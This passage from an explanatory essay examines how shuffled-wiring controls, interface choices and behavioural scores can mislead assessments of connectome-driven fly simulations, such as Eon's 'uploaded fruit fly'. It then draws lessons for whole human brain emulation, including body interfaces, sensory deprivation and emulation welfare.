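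The rebuild scored 71% against the original's 95%, missing the target Muñoz Arias had set in advance of coming within 15 percentage points. The description left some choices open, including the layout of the arenas, and these may account for part of the gap. The gap makes the rebuild a poor guide to how many sources the original fly should have reached. It matters much less for where the steering comes from, because the original team's own rescue, run with the original code, supports the same conclusion.

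When Muñoz Arias ran the rebuilt loop with the male connectome, MaleCNS, the shuffled network outscored the real one by 23.6 sources to 19.7. This result deserves less weight because in this run the rebuild divided each network's valence by that network's own output at rest, so a shuffled network with weak output could still end up with a strong valence. The original fixed constant would have prevented this.

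Both sides' data support a fairly modest claim. Under this readout, the real wiring carries activity from the smell receptors to the mushroom body's output neurons, and a fully shuffled network does not. That activity turns the odour rule on. The wiring does not find the direction of the food, and the gap between 95% and 18% is no measure of how well a fly's brain navigates. Muñoz Arias does not treat this as a flaw peculiar to one study. Any rule between network and body can turn a single number into behaviour, and then "a null network then tests the readout, not a circuit". (*Null network* is another term for a rewired control.)

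The choice of readout also determined whether learning was visible. When Minnick and colleagues taught simulated flies to avoid an odour, they tried two ways of reading the valence and two sets of synapses to weaken. The table shows how many of 20 trained flies still reached the odour's source.

| Readout | Weaken synapses throughout the mushroom body | Weaken them only where flies learn aversion |
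|---|---|---|
| Total spikes of all output neurons | 19 | 20 |
| Approach spikes minus avoidance spikes | 2 (the rest walked past) | 0 (all turned away) |

The first readout is a total, which can never be negative, so no amount of training could make the fly turn away. The second fits what biologists know about these neurons better, and the team committed to it before the main runs. Still, someone who saw only the top row would conclude that the network could not learn to avoid an odour.

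### What each kind of shuffle can show

Shuffling a network's connections destroys some of its features and preserves others. If a behaviour disappears after the shuffle, it depended on something the shuffle destroyed, which may be much less specific than the exact pattern of connections.

The full shuffle used in the odour experiment destroys almost all the structure in the wiring. In BANC, the smell receptors make 203,937 synapses onto 616 projection neurons, an average of 331 each. Scattered at random over the model's 172,433 neurons, the same synapses would average just over one each. A resting neuron needs about 160 at once to fire, so the signal would usually stop at the first step. As expected, the rewired mushroom body was nearly silent, with 2% of its neurons active against 77% in the intact fly in the runs the team recorded in full. Outperforming this control shows only that the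 network has an organised pathway from smell to the mushroom body, which was not in doubt.

Muñoz Arias therefore used a series of shuffles, each preserving more of the original network than the last, and another that kept the connections and shuffled only their strengths.

| What the shuffle changes | What it preserves | What a lost behaviour needs |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, across the whole nervous system | Each neuron's sign and total output | Some organised pathway |
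| Targets, within a broad class and side of the body | Which classes connect | More than the general layout |
| Targets, within a cell type | Which cell types connect | Particular cells within a type |
| Targets, within a cell type and leg segment | Which types connect, and in which leg | Particular cells serving the same leg |
| Synapse counts, among each neuron's outputs | Who connects to whom | The right connection strengths |

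In BANC, sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis motor neuron MN9 fire 20 times per second. MN9 was silent after either of the first two shuffles, but fired 24 to 45 times per second after shuffling within cell types. Shuffling the synapse counts also silenced it. So this feeding response depends on the right cell types being connected with roughly the right strengths, but the exact partners within a type don't seem to matter.

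The leg-segment version is needed because shuffling only within a cell type can make the exact partners seem more important than they are. The simpler shuffle suppressed the simulated leg rhythm, but it also moved inputs from one leg to another. When each neuron stayed with its own leg, much of the rhythm returned.

About a quarter of BANC's neurons have no cell type, so the within-type shuffle has to group them by class instead, which makes it a coarser control.

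A control also needs enough shuffled copies. Suppose a behaviour does not depend on the wiring at all. The real network is then just one more draw from the same distribution as $n$ shuffled ones, and the chance that it lands at either extreme is

$$p = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

Most of these tests compare the real connectome with five shuffled copies. Even if the wiring made no difference, the real connectome would score above or below all five one time in three. With ten copies the chance is still 18%, and it takes 39 to reach the conventional 5%. Muñoz Arias therefore treats a single result from five copies as suggestive and looks for agreement across several kinds of shuffle and both connectomes.

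A shuffled network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In the MaleCNS fly with all its senses on, an approaching disc still triggered take-off signals in every run after either the within-type shuffle or the synapse-count shuffle. However, some of the networks with shuffled synapse counts also signalled take-off when nothing was approaching. A test that used only approaching discs would count these networks as successes.

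Shuffled-wiring controls need particular care with the connections nearest the interface. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foraging animals over 600 generations, some with a compressed version of the FlyWire brain and others with randomised wiring. Park detected no advantage for the real wiring averaged over the whole run, and in a final test it did slightly worse than both controls. When Park instead preserved every connection leaving a sensory neuron or entering a motor neuron and shuffled only the interior, the real and shuffled brains performed practically the same. A general shuffle can create or remove short routes from senses to muscles, and such routes may help a foraging animal regardless of the rest of its wiring. Park recommends reporting these routes along with the usual count of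 connections per neuron.

A better test shuffles the wiring in a way that suits the claim. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) does this for the brain of a fly larva, with no body and no training. In that model, the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine how large the network's overall response is, while the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go. The exact wiring should therefore matter to a claim that a stimulus reaches the correct muscle, but not to a claim that the network merely responds strongly.

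### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

Eon's embodied fly, which uses a few hand-picked neurons to command NeuroMechFly's controllers, brought the same issue to a much larger audience. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (8 March 2026), Eon's chief executive, Andregg, described the fly as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". According to the announcement, this required only the connections, their synapse counts and signs, and a simple neuron model.

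The figure matches the overall score of Shiu and colleagues' brain model, which had no body. The announcement included the caveats that the motor neurons could not be traced to muscles, because nobody had scanned the body, and that the model cannot form long-term memories. Andregg also wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, and that the company takes seriously the possibility that it experiences something.

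Two days later, Eon Systems published a more restrained technical post. The company describes the fly there as "an integration effort" built from existing models and says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads.

Some of the objections came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the connectome acts "as a switch" to trigger "pre-programmed scripts". The walking controller can therefore hide errors in the brain model, and the environment may too. If the fly should groom when it meets dust and eat when it meets sugar, there may be only one sensible action at any moment, so the video gives little evidence of a decision.

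In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon has not published enough to tell whether its model does better than a random network. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. He added that the company had partly aimed to show that the subject was exciting and no longer science fiction.

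The two sides disagree less about what the simulation does than about what to call it. The Carboncopies Foundation defines an emulation as a system that reproduces the relevant behaviours of another by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. By that standard, the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and reaching the food doesn't show that they do. An upload should also carry the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. Eon has shown neither, and calling the simulation an "upload" goes considerably beyond what its own technical post supports.

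Brunton's team rushed out the digital sphinx in response to Eon, but the two systems use different interfaces, which makes the sphinx a less direct rebuttal. The sphinx's decoder learned to turn the worm's activity into leg torques, whereas Eon's post describes hand-chosen mappings that pass a few firing rates to a controller that already works. Shuffling the wiring in Eon's brain model would be a useful but ambiguous test. The motor neuron MN9 almost never responds to sugar in a shuffled brain, so the fly would probably stop eating, and this could look like proof that the wiring produces feeding behaviour. Replacing the brain with a short script that maps sugar to eating and dust to grooming would show more clearly how much of the behaviour in Eon's video depends on the connectome.

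Internal activity can distinguish networks that behave alike. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) trained models of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. In a pilot, networks with 70% of their connections moved retained a heading over 40 time steps as well as networks with the real wiring. But in a working compass, the states for different headings should form a closed ring, since turning through 360° leads back to the start. All four successfully trained networks with the real wiring had such a ring, and none of the 12 shuffled ones did. Carboncopies Foundation asks for this kind of evidence, which also partly answers the reviewer's question about how to recognise a meaningless model from the inside.

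### Checks for an embodied simulation

Taken together, these cases suggest six checks. The cheap ones come first.

1. **Run the interface alone.** Replace the network's output with a constant, random noise or a short script, and switch off each hand-written rule in turn. Include a random walk at the animal's own speed to measure chance, and a controller that knows where the food is to measure how hard the task is. In the odour arenas, a program that walked straight to the nearest source and slid along walls reached all 32, so a high score there requires no great intelligence once something supplies the direction.

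2. **Fix the numbers that pass from network to body.** List them, hold each at its normal value and repeat the test with intact, rewired and damaged networks. If all three now perform equally well, the network was supplying a setting. This is easy when one valence or a few firing rates cross the boundary. It is hopeless for a model like FlyGM, whose decoder reads about 47,600 numbers, and there the best substitute is to train the same interface on other networks.

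3. **Rewire the network at the level of the claim.** A claim about cell types calls for a shuffle within broad classes, and a claim about exact partners calls for one within cell types. Preserve the connections at the sensory and motor ends in at least one version, and test every version without the stimulus as well as with it. If the interface was trained, train it again for each shuffled network, or the real wiring will have an unfair advantage.

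4. **Replay the commands without feedback.** Change the starting position first, so that a path that merely happened to suit the arena no longer works. Muñoz Arias also tried the odour arenas with no odour rule, letting descending neurons do all the steering. The BANC fly reached 5.0 sources, which beat both the fully rewired network and a random walk and could easily have passed for weak navigation. Its replayed commands reached 4.4, a difference well within chance, so the advantage came from the shape of its path. A large drop on replay has a narrower meaning. It shows that feedback matters, but the feedback may run through the interface, as it did in the original odour experiment.

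5. **Repeat the test on a second connectome.** The title of the compass study gives the reason: errors and choices made in reconstructing a map can change a circuit as much as the difference between two animals. Trained models are especially fragile. In the pilot, changing all the weights by just 1% in the worst possible direction raised the typical heading error from 3° to 21°. Keep the interface's constants the same for both maps, or fix a rule for rescaling them beforehand, because rescaling can by itself reverse a comparison between real and shuffled wiring.

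6. **List every assumption.** Muñoz Arias keeps a numbered register of about 150, each with its source and a way to test it, and names the engineered parts in use beside every result. Write down the criteria for success before the runs as well, as both sides of the odour dispute did. The register is long because small choices can matter a great deal, as the guessed maximum firing rate of the leg sensors did for the leg reflex.

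## What the animal models imply for human brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy one particular brain into software by scanning its structure in detail and running a model that works the same way internally. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so for now the lessons from worms and flies can only be tested against plans for doing so.

### Where the human plans stop

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, come closest to saying where the boundary should be. One of their assumptions, brain-centeredness, is that "only the brain and some parts of the body need to be simulated", but they don't specify which parts. Their design connects a brain emulator to a body simulator and an environment simulator. The body simulator turns motor signals into movement and sends back sensory signals, perhaps along with information about the body's state, such as glucose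 levels.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an *adequate* body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, from a *convincing* one, which feels nearly or exactly like the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the body is not a major bottleneck. Their reasoning is mostly about computing power. Scaling up a detailed simulation of 30 arm muscles to the body's roughly 600 gives about a hundred trillion operations per second. A convincing environment would take several hundred trillion, which is still a tiny part of what the brain would need.

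The fly projects had little trouble simulating a body either, but they had trouble connecting the nervous system to it. Eon's team had to guess how much a firing rate should change a step, and neither of the connectomes Muñoz Arias tested could make a simulated fly stand. A faster computer would not solve either problem. Sandberg and Bostrom do acknowledge that standing and walking may need fairly complex models, and that new emulations may have to learn to use their bodies.

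*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* leaves open whether an emulation should cover the entire body and nervous system, the brain alone, or just a region such as the cortex, and treats this as a question for experiment. Its definition of "whole brain" doesn't settle the question, because a model qualifies with 90% of the brain's neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, so a model could qualify while leaving out 8.6 billion, more than 600 times the number in the spinal cord.

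Shorter definitions of brain emulation mention a body without specifying it. Sandberg (2014) asks for "an adequate virtual or real embodiment" in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Eth and colleagues (2013), as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, list simulating an environment and body among four essential technologies.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Neither of Eon's March 2026 posts specifies where a mouse or human emulation would separate the nervous system from the body, although Andregg wrote that the company plans to scan "both the brain and the body".

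Eon's mouse schedule looks very optimistic. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a lead researcher on the 2025 report estimates that mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million, down from an earlier projection of up to 17 years. To meet its schedule, Eon would need a much faster method, or a model that doesn't start from a complete map.

A Stanford initiative aims to build a digital twin of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A trained model can match a brain's outputs without sharing its internal workings, so the lessons from trained fly controllers would also apply to the digital twin.

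### Three places to cut a human nervous system

The fly's cuts have fairly close human counterparts.

| Cut | What the model keeps | What the builder must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only | The brain, including the motor neurons for the eyes, face and tongue | The spinal cord's work, the sense organs and a body |
| Brain and spinal cord | The brain, the cord and the motor neurons for the limbs and trunk | Sense organs, muscles, outlying nerve clusters and a body |
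| Up to sense organs and muscles | All of the above, plus models of the retina, inner ear, skin receptors and muscles | The rest of the body and a world |

Emulating a human brain without the spinal cord would keep some local loops intact, as it does in the fly. The motor neurons that move the eyes are in the brainstem, so an emulated brain could in principle move simulated eyes without a substitute for the spinal cord. It would still need a simulated retina, because the retina processes an image before the optic nerve transmits it.

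The severed nerve fibres are harder to count in humans than in the fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, so no human equivalent of the BANC counts exists. The table gives heavily rounded sizes for some of the main bundles, based on rough figures from textbook anatomy.

| Bundle, both sides together | Approximate axons | Brain-only cut | Brain-and-cord cut |
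|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves | 2 million | Severs them | Severs them |
| Cochlear nerves (hearing) | 60,000 | Severs them | Severs them |
| Corticospinal tracts (cortex to cord) | 2 million | Severs them | Keeps them |
| Sensory roots of the spinal nerves | Over 1 million | Leaves them outside the model | Severs them |
| Motor roots of the spinal nerves | 400,000 | Leaves them outside the model | Severs them |

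The third cut keeps all five bundles inside the model. The table is too incomplete to rank the other two cuts by total. It omits the sense of smell, several cranial nerves and the tracts that carry sensation up the spinal cord. The classic counts of the spinal roots also left out the thinnest fibres.

Even so, human outputs follow the same pattern as the fly's, with more output neurons passing through the neck than running from the nervous system to the body. The corticospinal tracts alone have about five times as many axons as the motor roots. Someone who emulates only the brain therefore has more commands to interpret than someone who includes the spinal cord, and those commands are further removed from the muscles.

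Human anatomy offers one advantage over the fly's. Few of the neurons that run through the fly's neck have a known function, and an interface has to treat many of them individually. Much of the human brain's sensory and motor wiring is laid out as a map, with neighbouring neurons serving neighbouring points on the retina or parts of the body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives this layout as a reason to think an emulation could accept structured input without its original sense organs. A builder could set the interface's rules by position on the map, though position alone does not determine how fast an axon should fire.

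### Would a human brain need a stand-in for its cord?

A simulated fly brain that stops at the neck can set a direction, but something else has to coordinate the legs. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected much the same of a human brain emulation. They cited evidence that spinal neurons learn and that the networks for standing and stepping are too flexible to be hardwired. An emulation of the brain alone would lose whatever control the person's spinal cord had learned.

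They suggest attaching a generic spinal cord, scanned once and reused, and letting the brain adapt to it. Like rehabilitation, this might take months of the emulation's own time, during which the body would be "essentially paralysed".

The analogy weakens here because most of the fly models cannot learn. Eon's fly will always use its hand-chosen gains, whereas an emulated person with the wrong gains could practise. Sandberg told Gizmodo that new emulations would probably spend much time fine-tuning their bodies. An extra pair of arms would need new cortex to control them and a fair amount of training, even if the builders sped up learning in the motor system.

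But this solution works only if the model can learn. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates the computing needs of two kinds of human emulation, and neither includes long-term changes in synapses. Even the more detailed one, which gives each neuron five compartments with realistic ion channels, could not form new memories. If such a brain were attached to a generic spinal cord, whatever the builder set at the start would stay fixed, as in the fly model.

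The plan for a generic cord also more or less requires an emulation that runs close to real time. At a hundredfold slowdown, three months of rehabilitation would take 25 years. Sandberg and Bostrom note that most large neural simulations of their time ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, but they expect early emulations to run close to real time.

Attaching the spinal cord would also be harder than attaching a fly's nerve cord. Researchers who join a fly brain to another fly's nerve cord can look for the same cell types on both sides of the neck. Two people's corticospinal axons don't match one to one, so the first connections would be partly arbitrary and learning would have to correct them.

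If a project can scan a person's spinal cord, the extra computation is no reason to leave it out of the emulation. The cord has about 13.5 million neurons and weighs 2.5% as much as the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the extra load of scanning and simulating it negligible. About one in 6,400 of a human's central neurons is in the cord, compared with about one in eight of a fly's.

Simulated flies with complete nerve cords still cannot walk without help, possibly because the strengths of their synapses are wrong. A human scan would face the same difficulty, so including the spinal cord might not be enough to make an emulated person walk. Human walking also seems to depend more on the brain. Headless flies can walk, but people whose spinal cord is completely severed generally cannot walk unaided. If a stand-in replaced the human cord, the emulated brain would therefore have to provide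 more of the control of walking than a fly's brain does.

The loss is tolerable for some purposes. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people with spinal injuries keep their identity, so paralysis would limit an emulation's usefulness more than it would change who the person is. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that people survive the loss of limbs, organs, retinas and cochleas with their memories intact, which favours a generic body. But it also notes that learned skills are tuned to one body's proportions and muscles, and that the body's chemistry constantly affects mood and drive. The case for a generic body is therefore stronger for memory than for skill or temperament.

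### Is silence a neutral input for a human brain?

Leaving sensory neurons silent reversed the steering of a simulated fly, because an inhibitory neuron had no activity to reduce. The human cortex is active even in a dark, quiet room, so a faithful emulation of it should not fail this way.

That protection comes from the biology, and a simple model may not have it. The less demanding of the two human scenarios in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses the same kind of leaky integrate-and-fire neuron as the fly models. A network of these neurons, whatever its size, can be silent until something drives it. A builder who adds random background activity to compensate will probably have to choose the amount carefully, because in the fly tests, background that corrected one pathway weakened others.

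Missing input causes a different problem in people. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments from the 1960s in which sensory or motor deprivation appeared to produce intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. A missing signal can also produce a sensation, as hearing loss often comes with tinnitus. Because a living brain reacts to missing input, omitting input is less safe in a good human emulation than in a crude fly model.

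How long the inputs stay silent therefore matters. Sandberg and Bostrom think an entry-level emulation could lack some senses and would need a body only as far as short-term function requires one. They consider embodiment and communication important for long-term function. A test lasting a few simulated minutes could reasonably leave most inputs silent, but one lasting weeks could not. These durations are in simulated time, so an emulation running at ten times normal speed and left without input over a two-day weekend would go through 20 days of deprivation.

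A scan of preserved tissue does not capture the brain's ongoing activity, so an emulation would have to start without it. This may be less of a concern. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people have recovered from coma, and from cold-water near-drownings in which brain activity temporarily stopped. They expect the loss to cause amnesia for the time just before the scan. These recoveries are evidence that a brain can survive a pause in its activity, but they do not show that it can do without input afterward, because the patients' brains restarted inside their own bodies with every nerve still connected.

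Instead of leaving an emulation's nerve inputs silent, builders could use recordings from real nerves. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest recording normal activity along the nerves and spinal cord, which would provide data to check a body model against. Builders could also play the same recording to several versions of an emulation and compare the results. Recordings would work well for such tests, but they would be a poor long-term substitute for a body because they do not respond to movement. Sandberg told Gizmodo that people see by moving their eyes, so projecting patterns onto the visual cortex would not reproduce normal experience.

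The best evidence that crude input can be enough comes from cochlear implants, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* compares with an emulation's interface. Their users learn to understand speech from a signal much simpler than a healthy ear's. But these users have brains that can learn, and their other senses are usually intact. A brain-only emulation would get all its senses from new interfaces at once.

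### Does good behaviour show that the input is good?

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation anticipates part of the digital sphinx, the worm connectome that walked in a fly's body. They describe a system by its internal state $x$, its input $I$ and its output $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

The function $f$ determines how the state changes, and $g$ converts the state into output. A model has its own functions, $F$ and $G$. It is a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the system it models when given the same inputs. It is an emulation only if $F$ also matches $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states, and the similar outputs are not due to the form of $G$. In the sphinx, $G$ was the trained decoder, which produced the walk.

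The definition compares two systems that receive the same input, which is hard to arrange when the brain is simulated without its body. The interface then supplies a substitute for the input $I$, so even a perfect copy of $f$ will drift into states that the original brain would not have entered.

A simulation's behavior may not reveal errors in its input or internal state. Suppose a system's state follows $x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + I$ and it walks whenever $x$ is above 5. With the correct input of 1, the state settles at 10, but with an input of 0.6 it settles at 6. The system walks in both cases, so anyone who watched only the walking would miss a 40% error in the input and the state.

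For example, the simulated fly found 95% of the food even though most of its sensory neurons received no input and its mushroom body was far too active.

This lesson transfers to humans better than the others because it depends on how an output relates to a state, not on brain size. It is also a problem for the "embodied Turing test", which Zador and colleagues proposed and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes. A virtual animal would pass if its behaviour in new situations were indistinguishable from a real animal's, even if its internal workings differed. New situations make it harder for a poor brain model to pass, but one with a good enough controller still could.

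ZAPBench, a benchmark for larval zebrafish, tests how well a model predicts neural activity rather than behavior. The model must predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the preceding 10 seconds. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that internal states can matter more than task performance when the goal is to upload a person. It wants builders to compare a model's activity with the real brain's even when the animal is not performing a task.

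Unlike a simulated fly, a human emulation could tell its builders that something was wrong, such as numbness in its legs, and could describe the fault precisely enough to help correct it. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it could make adjusting a human interface faster than adjusting a fly's.

A report, however, is still an output that has to pass through an interface. If that interface is a speech decoder trained on large amounts of human language, it could turn poor neural activity into fluent, reassuring sentences, much as the sphinx's decoder turned a worm's activity into a fly's gait. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a related example, in which a language model trained on someone's diary produces a plausible but made-up answer about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. Simple channels, such as moving a simulated eye left for "yes"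 and right for "no", would be safer because the decoder could add little to the emulation's answer.

Self-reports also have gaps. A person might not notice a slow change in mood, or might notice it and not connect it with a missing hormone. Someone in severe distress or confusion might be unable to report at all. An emulation that could not form new memories would have trouble comparing today's sensations with yesterday's.

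Builders could test an interface before any emulation depends on it. Sandberg and Bostrom propose that a simulated body should ideally "fool" a real animal connected to it. This would test the input on a brain that is known to work, so errors in a brain model couldn't affect the result. None of the fly and worm projects described here has included such a test.

### Would the input be tolerable?

If an emulation can feel, a bad input could harm it as well as spoil an experiment. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the original animals. According to BioEdge, his idea is that people should assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives his example that if pinching a living mouse's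 tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse.

The principle applies to deprivation as well as pain. Sandberg told Gizmodo that virtual mice or dogs without a good sense of smell would have impaired lives, and that researchers know little about how things smell to a rodent. An emulated mouse might run a maze well by sight and touch even though it lacks the sense it relies on most.

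Judging a fly model by its movement can't reveal this kind of harm. Movement scores measure whether the body reached the food or stayed upright, and they would be the same whether the missing senses felt like nothing, numbness or something worse. A richer virtual world helps only if the interface carries its signals to neurons that respond to them. Andregg wrote that Eon is working to give its fly "a rich environment, not just a test box", but even surrounded by flowers, the fly would receive little more than taste, virtual dust and a visual signal that hardly affects its behaviour.

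Many people would say, with good reason, that present models are too simple for the question to arise. The standard fly model reduces each neuron to a voltage and a synaptic input, and it has no hunger, hormones, learning or background activity. It falls well short of an emulation, so it is doubtful whether Sandberg's principle applies to it.

Theories of consciousness do not settle whether these simulations have experiences. Some, taken literally, imply that even very simple systems have a trace of experience, while others imply that no software does. For today's simulated flies, the argument that they are too simple to have experiences seems much the stronger one. It will weaken as builders add learning, internal states and background activity, as most of them want to do.

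Some aspects of a human emulation's welfare would depend directly on the interface between its brain and simulated body. Pain from injury would reach the brain only if the body simulator activated the pain receptors, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that pain from simulated inflammation may be unnecessary. Even without pain signals, an emulated brain could still feel fear, confusion or boredom. Sandberg and Bostrom think a merely adequate environment would probably seem confining or lacking in stimulation, and that a convincing one might be necessary for long-term mental well-being.

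A person could consent to waking up paralysed or without a sense of smell, but consent to an untested interface is harder because nobody could describe the experience in advance. Short runs in which the emulation had a simple way to answer questions would limit the harm, provided that the builders had agreed beforehand which answers or failures to answer would make them stop.
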